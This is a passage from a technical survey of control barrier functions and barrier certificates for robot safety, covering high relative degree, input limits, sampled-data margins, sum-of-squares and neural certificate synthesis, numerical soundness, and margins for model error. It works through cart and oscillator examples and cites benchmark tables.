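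*Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) describes the same problem for a car that must keep its distance from the car in front. The *relative degree* of a function is the number of times one must differentiate it before the input appears. Position has relative degree two when the input is an acceleration. The cart's h, which includes the velocity, has relative degree one whenever the cart is approaching.

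No other formula can make the whole set p ≥ 0 safe either, because the set includes carts that can no longer stop in time. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) gives the extreme case of a cart that touches the wall while moving towards it at the speed of light.

A barrier function of relative degree one can also fail when the input is limited. Agrawal and Panagou (2021), in *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, take the system ẋ = x + u with |u| ≤ 1, where the safe states are x ≤ 2. The input appears in the first derivative of h = 2 − x, but at x = 2 the state still grows at a rate of 1 even when u = −1. The controller can stop the growth only when x ≤ 1, so the invariant set has to be smaller than the safe set.

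### High-order functions and input limits

Xiao and Belta deal with relative degree by building a chain of functions. For the cart, the chain starts with p and continues with

ψ = dp/dt + a₁p = v + a₁p.

If ψ never becomes negative, p satisfies the ordinary barrier condition with rate a₁ and so never becomes negative either. Since ψ contains the velocity, its derivative contains u, and the filter can enforce dψ/dt ≥ −a₂ψ. Written out, this is

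u ≥ −(a₁ + a₂)v − a₁a₂p.

The cart must start with both p ≥ 0 and ψ ≥ 0. For relative degree three or more, the chain gets longer. The *exponential* control barrier functions in the 2019 overview are the special case in which each link uses a constant rate, as in the cart example. Ames and colleagues illustrate them with a simulated two-legged robot on stepping stones, where missing a stone by a few centimetres would cause a fall. Two such functions keep the swinging foot inside one circle and outside another, so it lands on the next stone.

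High-order functions bring the input into the condition, but the condition can still require more braking than is available. With a₁ = 0.5, consider a cart 6 m from the wall and moving towards it at 3 m/s. It needs 4.5 m to stop, so it is safe. But ψ = 0 at this state, and the filter requires u ≥ 1.5 whatever the value of a₂. No allowed input is that large, so the quadratic program has no solution and the filter provides no input, even though the cart could still stop in time.

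Limiting the cart's speed solves the problem. As long as ψ ≥ 0, the filter never requires more than a₁|v|. If a₁ = 0.5 and the cart never exceeds 2 m/s, the requirement stays within the limit of 1 m/s². Kim recommends this kind of restriction, where the designer claims safety only for a limited range of states. The guarantee then depends on the speed limit, which the controller must also enforce.

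A larger a₁ admits more starting states but increases the u that the filter requires. A cart 1 m from the wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s satisfies ψ ≥ 0 only if a₁ is at least 2, and with a₁ = 2 the filter requires u ≥ 4. No a₁ satisfies ψ ≥ 0 for a cart that already touches the wall and is moving towards it, an exception Xiao and Belta also point out.

In 2016, Ames, Xu and colleagues left open the question of how to handle constraints of high relative degree when inputs are limited. *High Relative Degree Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2021) defines the task as finding, for a given constraint, a function whose associated set lies inside the constraint set and can be kept invariant with bounded inputs.

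Agrawal and Panagou do this by shrinking the set in stages. At each state they find the *worst* allowed input and define

b₁ = the smallest value of dh/dt + a₀h over all allowed inputs.

Where b₁ ≥ 0, every allowed input satisfies the condition for h. So a controller that keeps b₁ from becoming negative also keeps h from becoming negative. If no controller can do that within the input limits, the designer applies the same step to b₁, and so on. At the last stage, it is enough that *some* allowed input satisfies the condition.

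For the system ẋ = x + u, the choice of a₀ determines both the size of the inner set and whether the proof works. b₁ is at least 0 when x ≤ (2a₀ − 1)/(a₀ + 1). With a₀ = 1, the inner set is x ≤ 0.5, which is safe but smaller than necessary. With a₀ = 2, it is x ≤ 1, the largest possible set. With a₀ = 3, it is x ≤ 1.25, but above x = 1 even the strongest input cannot stop the state from growing, so b₁ fails the last test.

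The resulting filter takes about as much computation to run as an ordinary one, since it uses only the last function in the sequence. The designer still has to prove the final condition at every state in the inner set. In *Composition of Control Barrier Functions With Differing Relative Degrees for Safety*, Rabiee and Hoagg (2023) instead give the input its own dynamics, which turns an input limit into a limit on the controller's state. They can then write this limit as another barrier function and use a smooth approximation of the minimum to merge all the barrier functions into one.

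### Candidates mistaken for certificates

Kim argues that papers on robot safety often don't prove that their function is a control barrier function. He describes papers that state the theorem for a general system, choose a function such as the squared distance to an obstacle minus a squared radius, build the quadratic program and declare the robot safe. But the theorem applies only if, at every state in the claimed set, some allowed input satisfies the condition. Until someone proves this, the function is only a *candidate*. Assuming that the condition can be met amounts to assuming that a safe controller exists, which is the theorem's conclusion.

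Adding a penalty for unsafe behaviour to a learning objective does not guarantee safety, because a larger reward can outweigh the penalty. A hard constraint does not guarantee safety either if the quadratic program may later have no solution.

In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) trains neural networks to account for the robot's motion by subtracting a correction from the distance to an obstacle. The correction is never negative, so the predicted safe set cannot overlap a detected obstacle, however inaccurate the network is. But a state outside the obstacle may still lead to a crash, and Derajić uses the more careful term "barrier candidates" for the learned functions in his safety filters.

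Kim's second complaint is that many papers state their theory for general systems and then test it on a robot whose input is its velocity. Such a robot stops as soon as the input is zero, so it is safe among fixed obstacles without a barrier function. The same is true of a robot arm modelled by its joint velocities. Moving obstacles make the problem harder, because standing still may no longer be safe.

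To demonstrate this, he simulated three systems: a robot controlled by velocity, a robot controlled by acceleration, and a three-joint arm controlled by joint velocity. The workspace measured 10 m by 10 m and contained ten round obstacles. He ran 100 trials of each configuration, with different starting points and goals. He compared barrier functions with a naive rule that only required the predicted position one or two 0.01-second steps ahead to be collision-free.

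The two systems controlled by velocity had no collisions under either method. The robot controlled by acceleration collided in 87–93% of trials under the naive rule. With a high-order control barrier function, its collision rate depended on the speed limit and on the gains a₁ and a₂, which Kim set equal. The table gives the percentage of trials that ended in a collision.

| Gains | 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s | 4 m/s | 5 m/s |
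|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 31 | 33 | 32 | 30 |
| 4 | 17 | 68 | 68 | 63 | 60 |
| 5 | 50 | 80 | 82 | 77 | 74 |

These results support the claim that success with a velocity-controlled robot is weak evidence of success with a robot that has inertia. They also show that a high-order function alone is not enough. Kim notes that zero collisions do not prove a setting valid, so even the first two rows are only test results.

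The cause of the collisions is less clear. The quadratic program had no solution in at most 8% of trials, far below the collision rate in the worst settings, so missing solutions seem to explain only a small part of the collisions. The cart's rule, that a₁ times the top speed must stay within the acceleration limit, does not explain them either. The robot's limit was 5 m/s², so a gain of 4 at 1 m/s satisfies the rule, yet 17% of trials with those settings ended in a collision. The rule covers one straight wall, not a robot steering between ten obstacles. Kim does not count how many published papers make the mistakes he describes, so his review shows that the gap matters but not how common it is.

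### Between samples

Discrete-time proofs don't cover what happens between samples, and a digital filter has the same problem. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) states that meeting the barrier condition only at the sampled instants is not sufficient for safety. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) also notes that the usual condition relies on a continuously updated input.

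Suppose the cart stands still 2 cm from the wall and the driver accelerates towards it at 1 m/s². Since v = 0, the filter accepts the command. If the filter holds this input for 0.2 seconds, the cart hits the wall at 0.2 m/s.

The usual remedy is a margin. For the cart, holding the input for T seconds can lower h by at most T² metres more than the condition allows, which is 4 cm for T = 0.2 and 0.1 mm for T = 0.01. The stricter condition

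dh/dt ≥ −a·h + T

makes up for this loss if a·T ≤ 1. Close to the wall, no allowed input may satisfy it, but the filter can then apply u = 1, which never lowers h. The cost is that an approaching cart has to brake fully whenever h is below T/a. With a = 0.5, this distance is 40 cm for T = 0.2 but only 2 cm for T = 0.01. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* makes the same point in general terms: a larger margin requires a larger input, so designers should look for the smallest margin that still gives a proof.

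Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting*, build such a margin into their filter, with the same limit on the product of rate and sampling period. In tests on models of a turning vehicle and a multirotor aircraft, the filter always found an allowed input and kept every trajectory safe. Their guarantee from one sample to the next still requires the quadratic program to have a solution.

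Another method predicts h at the end of the sampling period and compares it with the present value. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) proves safety at all times with a margin that grows with the period. The method does not require the relative degree, because an acceleration held for a whole period changes the position. For the cart, though, full braking for 0.01 seconds changes the position by only 0.05 mm, so the input limit would still make h = p fail.

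Some engineers accept small violations instead. *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) argues that at high sampling rates, violations between samples can be inconsequential and may even be undetectable. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that if the error from holding the input is small enough, a slightly enlarged set is forward invariant. A designer who cannot tolerate any violation can start with a smaller set, so that its enlarged version still fits inside the safe set.

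## How are barrier certificates found and checked?

The cart's certificate came from its stopping distance and the oscillator's from its energy. Most systems have no such obvious quantity to start from, so engineers choose a *template*, a formula with adjustable coefficients, and a program searches for coefficients that satisfy the certificate's conditions. These conditions must hold at infinitely many states, so the program can't check them one state at a time. Sum-of-squares programming uses algebra to prove the conditions as part of the search. Most neural network methods instead train a candidate on a finite sample of states and then try to prove it correct.

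### Sum-of-squares programming

The polynomial (x₁ + x₂)² + 3x₂² is never negative, because squares are never negative. Sum-of-squares programming proves that a polynomial is nonnegative by writing it as a sum of squares.

For the oscillator, take the template

B = ax₁² + bx₁x₂ + cx₂² − d,

with unknown numbers a, b, c and d. Since x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = −x₁ − x₂, the condition that B never rises becomes

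−dB/dt = bx₁² + (b + 2c − 2a)x₁x₂ + (2c − b)x₂² ≥ 0.

The program arranges these coefficients in a symmetric *Gram matrix* Q with rows (b, e) and (e, 2c − b), where e is half the coefficient of x₁x₂. With z = (x₁, x₂), the polynomial equals zᵀQz, and it is a sum of squares exactly when Q is *positive semidefinite*. For a matrix of this size, that means the two diagonal entries and the determinant are all at least 0.

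The energy-based certificate has a = c = 1 and b = 0. Q then has rows (0, 0) and (0, 2), which gives −dB/dt = 2x₂², the square of √2·x₂. The oscillator's other certificate, V − 1.6, has a = b = c = 1. Its Q has rows (1, ½) and (½, 1), and −dB/dt = (x₁ + ½x₂)² + ¾x₂².

For polynomials of higher degree, z also contains products such as x₁² and x₁x₂. Many Gram matrices then represent the same polynomial, and it is enough to find one that is positive semidefinite. The entries depend linearly on the unknown coefficients, so the search is a *semidefinite program*, a kind of convex optimisation problem that has efficient solvers.

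The conditions on the initial and unsafe states apply only on those sets, so the program adds *multipliers*. The initial states satisfy 1 − x₁² − x₂² ≥ 0. To prove that B ≤ 0 there, the program looks for sums of squares σ₀ and σ₁ such that

−B = σ₀ + σ₁·(1 − x₁² − x₂²).

At an initial state nothing on the right is negative, so B cannot be positive. For the energy-based B, σ₀ = 0 and σ₁ = 1 work. On the unsafe states, where x₁ − 1.5 ≥ 0, the identity

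B − 1.25 = (x₁ − 1.5)² + x₂² + 3·(x₁ − 1.5)

proves that B is at least 1.25. Anyone can check it by multiplying out.

Mihai Putinar proved in 1993 that such multipliers exist whenever a polynomial is strictly positive on a bounded set defined by polynomial inequalities, provided the description of the set meets a technical condition. His theorem does not limit their degree, but a program can only search up to a fixed degree. Chaubey and colleagues therefore raised the degree until each check of their finished certificates succeeded, and all the certificates passed at degree 12. A failure at a low degree does not show that a condition is false. Some polynomials, such as Motzkin's x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, are nonnegative everywhere but are not sums of squares.

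Problem size limits the method. A polynomial of degree 4 in 6 variables has 210 coefficients, and its Gram matrix has 28 rows. With 20 variables, the Gram matrix has 231 rows at degree 4 and 10,626 at degree 8. The derivative condition usually has a higher degree than B because it multiplies the gradient of B by the dynamics.

### Searching for a controller as well

If the controller is also unknown, the conditions contain products of unknowns. For the system ẋ = x + u with the controller u = −kx and the function h = 1 − px², the derivative is dh/dt = 2p(k − 1)x², which contains p times k. The problem is *bilinear*, meaning it is linear in p when k is fixed and linear in k when p is fixed, but not in both together. A semidefinite program therefore cannot handle it directly.

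The usual remedy is to alternate. Chaubey and colleagues look for h, a controller and a multiplier λ that satisfy dh/dt + λh ≥ 0, where λ is a polynomial of either sign. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start with a controller that respects the input limits and a guess for λ, and solve for h.
2. Keep the controller and multipliers fixed and solve for a new h that certifies at least every state the old one did.
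3. Keep the new h fixed and solve for a new controller and new multipliers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one of them has no solution or the iteration limit is reached, then return the last complete certificate.

Each step is convex and the certified set never shrinks. But the procedure can stop at a small set when a much larger one exists, and its result depends on the starting controller. In discrete time, the step that fixes h and searches for a controller is generally not convex. The condition evaluates h at the next state, which depends on the controller, so the controller's coefficients enter nonlinearly.

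Wajid and Sankaranarayanan (2025) avoid the products by choosing the input first. Their program picks a constant input from a finite list and solves a convex problem for a barrier function that works with that input. It then removes the sample states that this function covers and repeats the search for the rest, building a collection of barrier functions.

Sum-of-squares programs can also provide the proof that Kim found missing in many robotics papers. *Verification and Synthesis Methods for High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Pond and Hale, 2025) formulates programs that check whether one or several high-order functions are compatible with the input limits. A solution guarantees that the filter stays safe in operation.

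### Sines and cosines

The dynamics of a turning car contain the sine and cosine of its heading θ, which are not polynomials. One workaround is to divide the circle of headings into sectors and approximate each function with a straight line in each sector. The certificate must then hold despite the largest approximation error, which is 0.21 with 4 sectors and 0.019 with 16.

*Lifting* removes sines and cosines without approximation. It treats c = cos θ and s = sin θ as state variables with polynomial dynamics, c′ = −sω and s′ = cω, where ω is the turn rate, and adds the polynomial constraint c² + s² = 1. The method also covers exponentials, square roots and many combinations of them.

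Chaubey and colleagues compared the two approaches on a turning car with five state variables and a planar multirotor with six. Both vehicles had to avoid a disc of radius 0.1 m. The barrier functions had degree 4 and the controllers degree 2. Coverage is the share of 10,000 random states that lie in the certified set. The times are how long coverage took to come within one percentage point of its maximum.

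| Model | Method | Coverage | Minutes | Memory (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4 sectors | 45.3% | 6.1 | 2.32 |
| Car | 16 sectors | 51.1% | 32.8 | 3.36 |
| Car | Lifting | 55.9% | 5.9 | 3.23 |
| Multirotor | 4 sectors | 49.4% | 35.4 | 4.58 |
| Multirotor | 16 sectors | 51.9% | 170.3 | 7.79 |
| Multirotor | Lifting | 56.0% | 114.4 | 4.49 |

Lifting gave the best coverage on both models and was faster than the 16-sector version, but on the multirotor the 4-sector version took less than a third as long as lifting. The number of variables alone is a poor guide to computing time. Lifting adds a state variable, which raises the number of coefficients in the car's barrier function from 126 to 210, but it needs only one condition on dh/dt, whereas 16 sectors with four extreme errors each need 64.

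Another problem with the sector method is that a polynomial in θ can take different values at −180° and 180°, even though these headings are the same direction. In one test without a constraint to prevent this, the car's function had opposite signs at 38.66% of 10,000 pairs of equivalent states, so it certified a physical state at one heading value and rejected it at the other.

A smaller certified set also makes a safety filter more restrictive. In simulated runs past the obstacle, both methods kept every car safe, but only 92 of 500 cars reached their goal within 30 seconds with the 16-sector certificate, compared with all 500 with the lifted one. The median closest approach was 31 cm with sectors and 1 mm with lifting, so the lifted certificate left almost no room for model error. For the multirotor, the difference was small, with 366 and 386 of 443 runs reaching the goal.

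Both versions of Wajid and Sankaranarayanan's method were much faster. With 1,000 samples, the lifted version covered more than 99% of test states on each model in under half a minute, using 7 barrier functions for the car and 6 for the multirotor. The sector version needed 26 and 15 functions, respectively, and took almost two minutes. These tests used the domains from Wajid and Sankaranarayanan's own benchmarks, so the coverage figures are not directly comparable with those in the table.

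### Neural certificates and counterexamples

The template can also be a neural network, which can represent many more functions than a low-degree polynomial and does not require the dynamics to be polynomial. *A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2025) describes the method behind the tool FOSSIL 2.0. Training minimises a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network violates the conditions on a sample of states. The loss penalises positive values of B at initial states, negative values at unsafe states, and positive values of dB/dt at samples where B is close to 0.

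A low loss does not guarantee that the conditions hold at states between the samples, so FOSSIL uses *counterexample-guided synthesis*, a loop between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains a candidate, and the verifier searches the whole state space for a state that violates a condition. If the verifier finds one, the learner adds that state to the sample and trains again. If the verifier proves that none exists, the candidate is a certificate.

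Suppose the learner proposes B = x₁² + ½x₂² − 1 for the oscillator. This function is at most 0 on the initial states and at least 1.25 on the unsafe ones. But dB/dt = x₂(x₁ − x₂), which is about 0.18 near the state (0.906, 0.6), where B is almost exactly 0. The verifier can return a state like this as a counterexample. A single point provides little training information, so FOSSIL adds a cloud of random points around it and follows the slope of the function towards worse violations. Later rounds might produce V − 1.6, which passes. The energy-based certificate would fail because FOSSIL uses the strict condition on dB/dt.

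The verifier is a *satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver*, a program that decides whether any values of the variables make a logical formula true. FOSSIL gives it the negation of the conditions, so if the solver finds that no such values exist, the conditions are proved. The solver Z3 handles polynomials, and dReal also handles sines and exponentials. dReal never misses a real counterexample, but it may return a false one because it works with a small tolerance. The loop can therefore run forever on a valid candidate, but it cannot accept an invalid one as long as the solver works correctly.

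*Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) describes a tool that can train a controller alongside the certificate. The certificate then covers the closed loop with that controller. A control barrier certificate would require proof that every state has some suitable input, and this kind of nested claim is much harder for an SMT solver to check.

In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2021) also train the two networks together. In one example, a car follows a straight path at constant speed. It starts within 1 unit of the path and must never stray more than 5 units from it or turn more than 90° away from it. The controller has 5 hidden neurons and the certificate has 10. The certificate uses a smoothed activation function because B must be differentiable. Zhao and colleagues found that such controllers usually respected the safety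 constraints but could perform poorly in other ways, such as failing to settle on the path. They tried several remedies, including an extra stability term in the loss.

Edwards and colleagues ran each benchmark ten times from different random starting points and counted a run as failed if it had not succeeded within a set number of rounds, usually 25. A safety problem with two variables took 3.4 seconds on average, and every run succeeded. One with three variables and a learned controller took 12 seconds, and 90% of runs succeeded. One with eight variables took 52 seconds, and 70% of runs succeeded. Verification time varies widely. For a three-variable problem about convergence to a rest point, training took 0.03 seconds on average, but the whole run took 39 seconds on average and 288 at the slowest. Edwards and colleagues say that SMT solvers scale poorly, which limits every method that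 relies on them.

### Training on whole sets of states

*Bound propagation* is an alternative to SMT solvers. Given a box of states, it computes an interval that is certain to contain every value of a function on that box. The interval may be wider than the function's true range. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, so does x², and subtracting the intervals puts x − x² between −1 and 1, although its true range is 0 to 0.25. Halving the box and treating each half separately narrows the result to between −0.5 and 0.75. More splitting narrows it further but takes more computation.

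Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, build these bounds into the loss, so that they need no separate verifier. In every training step, their program does the following:

1. It computes a lower bound on B over all unsafe states and an upper bound over all initial states.
2. It splits the state space into pieces and discards those that provably contain no state with B = 0.
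3. It computes an upper bound on dB/dt over each remaining piece.
4. It adds up the amounts by which these bounds miss their targets, and adjusts the network to reduce the total.

When the total reaches zero, the bounds themselves prove all three conditions, and training stops. The bounds use zonotopes, shapes that record how quantities vary together, so they can be tighter than plain interval bounds, which treat the two terms in x − x² as unrelated.

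Kranzlmüller and colleagues ran the method ten times on each of 13 systems with two to nine variables, and every run succeeded. They compared it with FOSSIL, the sum-of-squares tool PRoTECT, and SynNBC, which trains neural certificates and checks them by sum-of-squares programming. The table gives mean times in seconds for some of the systems, and the success rate where it was below 100%.

| System | Variables | Set-based | FOSSIL | PRoTECT | SynNBC |
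|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 0.8 | 11.6 |
| Linear | 6 | 3.1 | 12.2 (70%) | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Linear | 8 | 1.0 | 47.7 (80%) | 67.8 | 25.6 |
| With exponential and sine | 2 | 19.0 | 0.1 | unsupported | unsupported |
| With sines | 9 | 1.1 | 1.6 | unsupported | unsupported |

PRoTECT took about nine times as long on the linear systems for every two variables added, which fits the growth of the Gram matrix. The set-based method has a clear advantage on the eight-variable system. FOSSIL was faster on 4 of the 13 systems, in one case by a factor of 190, although Kranzlmüller and colleagues describe it as consistently slower.

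The perfect success rate also depends on settings chosen separately for each system. In further tests, the network with the fewest layers never succeeded on the two-variable system with an exponential. A deeper network succeeded in between 0% and 90% of runs, depending on how finely the program split the state space. On the four-variable linear system, deeper networks often failed where the simplest one always worked.

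The results for high dimensions cover only simple certificates. For every system with more than three variables, the network had a single linear layer, so the certificate was a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant. Such a function has the same slope everywhere, which makes dB/dt easy to bound. The tests do not show that the method would find a curved certificate in nine dimensions. The computation needed for one training step grows only quadratically with the width of the network, but it is also proportional to the number of pieces. Splitting each of nine dimensions in half gives 512 pieces, and for the largest systems the program split only two of the dimensions.

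The number of variables is a poor guide to how difficult a problem is for FOSSIL. It solved the nine-variable system in 1.6 seconds. But according to Chaubey and colleagues, Wajid and Sankaranarayanan report that it did not finish within 10,000 seconds on either the five-variable car or the six-variable multirotor. Those two problems also required FOSSIL to find a controller that steered the vehicle around an obstacle in the middle of the space. Wajid and Sankaranarayanan found that their own method was slower than FOSSIL on small examples but could handle larger ones.

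### Rounding errors and other ways a proof can fail

Semidefinite solvers calculate with rounded numbers and stop when the constraints hold to within a small tolerance. Suppose a solver searching for the oscillator's energy-based certificate returns a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.999999. The Gram matrix then has a slightly negative determinant, and B rises at the state (1, 0.0000001). The rise is tiny and the oscillator is still safe, but B is no longer a certificate under the condition that it never rises. V − 1.6 remains valid with the same error in c because the determinant of its Gram matrix is well above zero. Edwards and colleagues call synthesis by numerical optimisation "numerically sensitive and generally unsound" because of such errors.

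A large enough smallest eigenvalue in the Gram matrix can restore the proof. Suppose the matrix has N rows, and the polynomial it describes differs from the intended one by at most δ in each coefficient. If the smallest eigenvalue is at least Nδ, some nearby matrix is positive semidefinite and describes the intended polynomial exactly. With 28 rows and an error of 10⁻⁸, an eigenvalue of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ is enough. The energy-based certificate has an eigenvalue of 0, which leaves no margin for error, but a designer can round its coefficients to whole numbers and check the identities exactly.

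Chaubey and colleagues rechecked each finished certificate with new sum-of-squares programs. This catches mistakes in the alternating search, but the recheck is also a numerical computation. Their safety filter also needs a limit on how much h can fall between samples. In the simulations, they estimated that limit with a numerical search and note that it is not certified. The guarantee for the running filter may therefore be incomplete even if the certificate is correct.

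FOSSIL also rounds the coefficients of its networks to make the formulas easier for the solver. This does not weaken the guarantee, because the solver proves the conditions for the rounded function. The guarantee still depends on the solver's code and on the translation of the network into a formula. A sum-of-squares identity is easier to check independently, since a short program can multiply it out. When an SMT solver reports that no counterexample exists, an outsider can check the result only if the solver also records a proof.

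The theorem that zero loss implies safety in set-based training assumes exact arithmetic. A program that uses floating-point numbers should therefore round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, or leave a margin larger than the accumulated rounding error. The loss function used by Kranzlmüller and colleagues includes a small margin for the unsafe states and for dB/dt, but none for the initial states, where an upper bound of exactly 0 counts as success.

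Even in a correct proof, the controller is a function of real numbers, but the computer runs it with limited precision, so the actual control input differs slightly from the one in the proof. A designer can treat this difference as another bounded disturbance.

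## How does a bound on model error become a deterministic guarantee?

Engineers rarely know a system's dynamics exactly, but they may know that a model f̂ is never wrong by more than ε. If the barrier condition includes a margin for any error up to ε, the proof covers the true system as well as the model.

### A margin for the worst error

Suppose the true dynamics are ẋ = f(x), and ‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖ ≤ ε at every state in the region X. By the chain rule, the true rate of change of B is

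dB/dt = ∇B·f̂ + ∇B·(f − f̂),

where the gradient ∇B lists the slopes of B in each state variable. The designer can calculate the first term from the model. The second term is unknown, but it is never larger than ‖∇B‖ε, the value it takes when the error points in the direction in which B rises fastest. So B never rises on the true system if

∇B·f̂ + ‖∇B‖ε ≤ 0.

This is the original condition on dB/dt with the model error treated as a disturbance. If the designer knows only the size of the error, a smaller margin is not enough, because the error could point in the worst direction at every state.

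Some certificates leave no margin for model error. At the state (1, 0), the oscillator's energy-based certificate has a derivative of 0 and a gradient of length 2, so the left side of the condition is 2ε and the condition fails for any nonzero error. The other certificate, B = V − 1.6, does leave a margin. On its zero level, B's derivative under the model is −1.6 and its gradient has length at most about 3.1, so B still falls there for every ε up to 0.51, which is enough to prove safety under the strict boundary condition. Requiring that B never rise anywhere would be too demanding, because the model hardly moves near its rest point and even a small error there could push the state outwards.

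A safety filter adds the margin to its linear inequality on the input, which becomes F + G·u ≥ −a·h + ‖∇h‖ε, with F and G calculated from the model. The bound ε must then hold for every state and every allowed input. It may vary with the state, so a model can be accurate in some places and poor in others.

### Room for the error

In discrete time, f̂(x) is the model's prediction of the next state, and the true next state lies within ε of it. If L is a Lipschitz constant of h, the true value of h at the next step is at least h(f̂(x)) − Lε. The designer therefore requires

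h(f̂(x)) ≥ (1 − a)h(x) + Lε,

where a is above 0 and at most 1. The true system then satisfies h(f(x)) ≥ (1 − a)h(x), so h never becomes negative.

At a rest point of the model, f̂(x) = x, and the condition reduces to h ≥ Lε/a. The safe set must therefore contain a state with at least that much margin. Suppose h is a drone's distance from a wall in metres, so L = 1, and the model can be wrong by up to 5 cm per step. With a = 0.1, the drone can hover no closer than 50 cm from the wall. A larger a reduces this distance but lets the drone approach the wall faster.

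The same number limits how far the system can leave the safe set if the designer omits the margin. h can then fall by an extra Lε at each step, but earlier losses shrink by a factor of 1 − a at each step, so if h starts at or above 0, it never falls below −Lε/a. The drone could end up as much as 50 cm past its safety limit.

For the oscillator, ε can be calculated using calculus. The model uses time steps of 0.1, and each step multiplies V by 0.91. With h = 1.6 − V, the model satisfies h(f̂(x)) = 0.91h(x) + 0.144. The true oscillator follows a curve during each step while the model moves in a straight line, and the two end at most ε = 0.0145 apart from any starting state with V ≤ 1.6. Since L is about 3.1 on this set, Lε is about 0.045. This is less than 0.144, so the condition holds with a = 0.09, and the proof for the model also applies to the true oscillator at the sampled instants. The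 proof allows errors up to about 0.046, where Lε/a reaches 1.6, the value of h at the rest point.

A bound on the model's error over a single step is enough to guarantee safety for all time, because the proof applies the barrier condition again from the true state at each step. It never uses predictions made a hundred steps ahead without correction, which would accumulate error.

### The cart with inaccurate brakes

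Consider again the cart with |u| ≤ 1 m/s², and suppose that its true acceleration differs from u by up to 0.2 m/s². Full braking may then deliver only 0.8 m/s². Stopping from 1 m/s takes 1/(2 × 0.8) = 0.625 m instead of 0.5 m, and the barrier function for an approaching cart becomes

h = p − v²/1.6.

In the worst case, dh/dt is −|v|(1 − u)/0.8, so the filter requires u ≥ 1 − 0.8a·h/|v|. Full braking always satisfies this. With a = 0.5, a cart approaching at 1 m/s may coast only when it is at least 3.125 m away, up from 2.5 m before. At 2 m, the filter requires u ≥ 0.45 instead of 0.25.

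The designer has to change the function h = p − v²/2, and with it the set, to allow for the model error. Adding a margin to the old function's condition does not work, because the filter would then require u ≥ 1.2 − a·h/|v|, which is more than the brakes can deliver when h is near zero.

The stopping distance the controller must allow for rises steeply as the possible error approaches the strength of the brakes, 1 m/s². An error of up to 0.5 m/s² doubles that distance, an error of up to 0.9 m/s² multiplies it by ten, and with an error of up to 1 m/s² the brakes may do nothing.

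Knowing the direction of the error also allows a smaller margin. The brakes affect only the velocity, so the cart's margin is 0.2|v|. The general formula with ‖∇h‖ would also allow for an error of 0.2 m/s in the rate at which the position changes, as if the cart could move toward the wall at zero velocity.

### Four kinds of error bound

The barrier proof shows that the system is safe *if* the error is at most ε everywhere. It provides no evidence that the error is that small, so the guarantee is only as well supported as the error bound. The table shows this for four ways an engineer might arrive at the cart's limit of 0.2 m/s².

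| Status of the bound | Where the limit of 0.2 comes from | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Proven | A calculation that covers every state and input of known equations | The cart never hits the wall, if the equations describe it |
| Conditional | Data plus an assumption that the data cannot confirm | The cart never hits the wall, if the assumption is also true |
| High-probability | A calculation that gives a false limit for at most a share β of possible data sets | With confidence 1 − β, the cart never hits the wall |
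| Merely measured | The largest error seen in tests | No guarantee |

A bound can belong to more than one row. Many bounds that hold with high probability also rely on an assumption that nobody can check.

### Bounds calculated from known equations

The sector method replaces sin θ with straight lines. In a sector w radians wide, the line joining the curve's end points differs from sin θ by at most w²/8, because the second derivative of sine never exceeds 1 in magnitude. Doubling the number of sectors halves w, which cuts this bound to a quarter.

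A polynomial model with bounded error is a *polynomial enclosure* if, at every state in the sector and for every allowed input, the true equations equal the model for some value of the error within its limits. Chaubey and colleagues require the barrier condition to hold for every error value within those limits. The error enters their model linearly, so if the condition holds at the extreme values, it also holds at all values in between. They note that some earlier work fits polynomials to the dynamics but leaves the fitting error out of the certificate's conditions, so the proof applies only to the polynomial model.

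Their alternative, lifting, has no approximation error but can make a certificate more conservative than necessary. For example, if a new variable y stands for eˣ, the program's only constraint on y is y ≥ 0, so the proof has to cover pairs of x and y that never occur.

A neural network can also serve as the model. In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) bound the distance between a network and the dynamics it approximates, then treat that distance as a bounded disturbance. They compute the bound from certified first-order models, which are linear approximations with a proven limit on their error. They also apply the method to network compression, where a small network replaces a large one and both functions are fully known.

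The same reasoning covers a network that imitates a known controller, such as a slower one based on optimisation. If the network's output is always within 0.2 of the original's, the difference affects the cart like an actuator error of at most 0.2, and a barrier function that allows for this error keeps the cart safe. Bound propagation over every state can prove such a limit.

A continuous network cannot closely imitate some controllers. If the cart's original controller jumps from full acceleration (−1) to full braking (1), the network must be off by at least 1 somewhere near the jump, which is as much as the full strength of the brakes.

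All these bounds compare one formula with another, so a proven ε for a car model with perfect tyres leaves out the tyres.

### Kernel regression

Without reliable equations, ε has to come from measurements. *Kernel regression* estimates an unknown function f, such as one component of the next state, by adding up bumps centred on the measured states. The *kernel* k(x, x′) gives the shape of the bumps, for instance exp(−(x − x′)²). The square of such a function's norm is the sum of αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of bumps, where αᵢ is the height of the bump centred on xᵢ. The norm measures complexity, so a function that varies sharply has a large norm.

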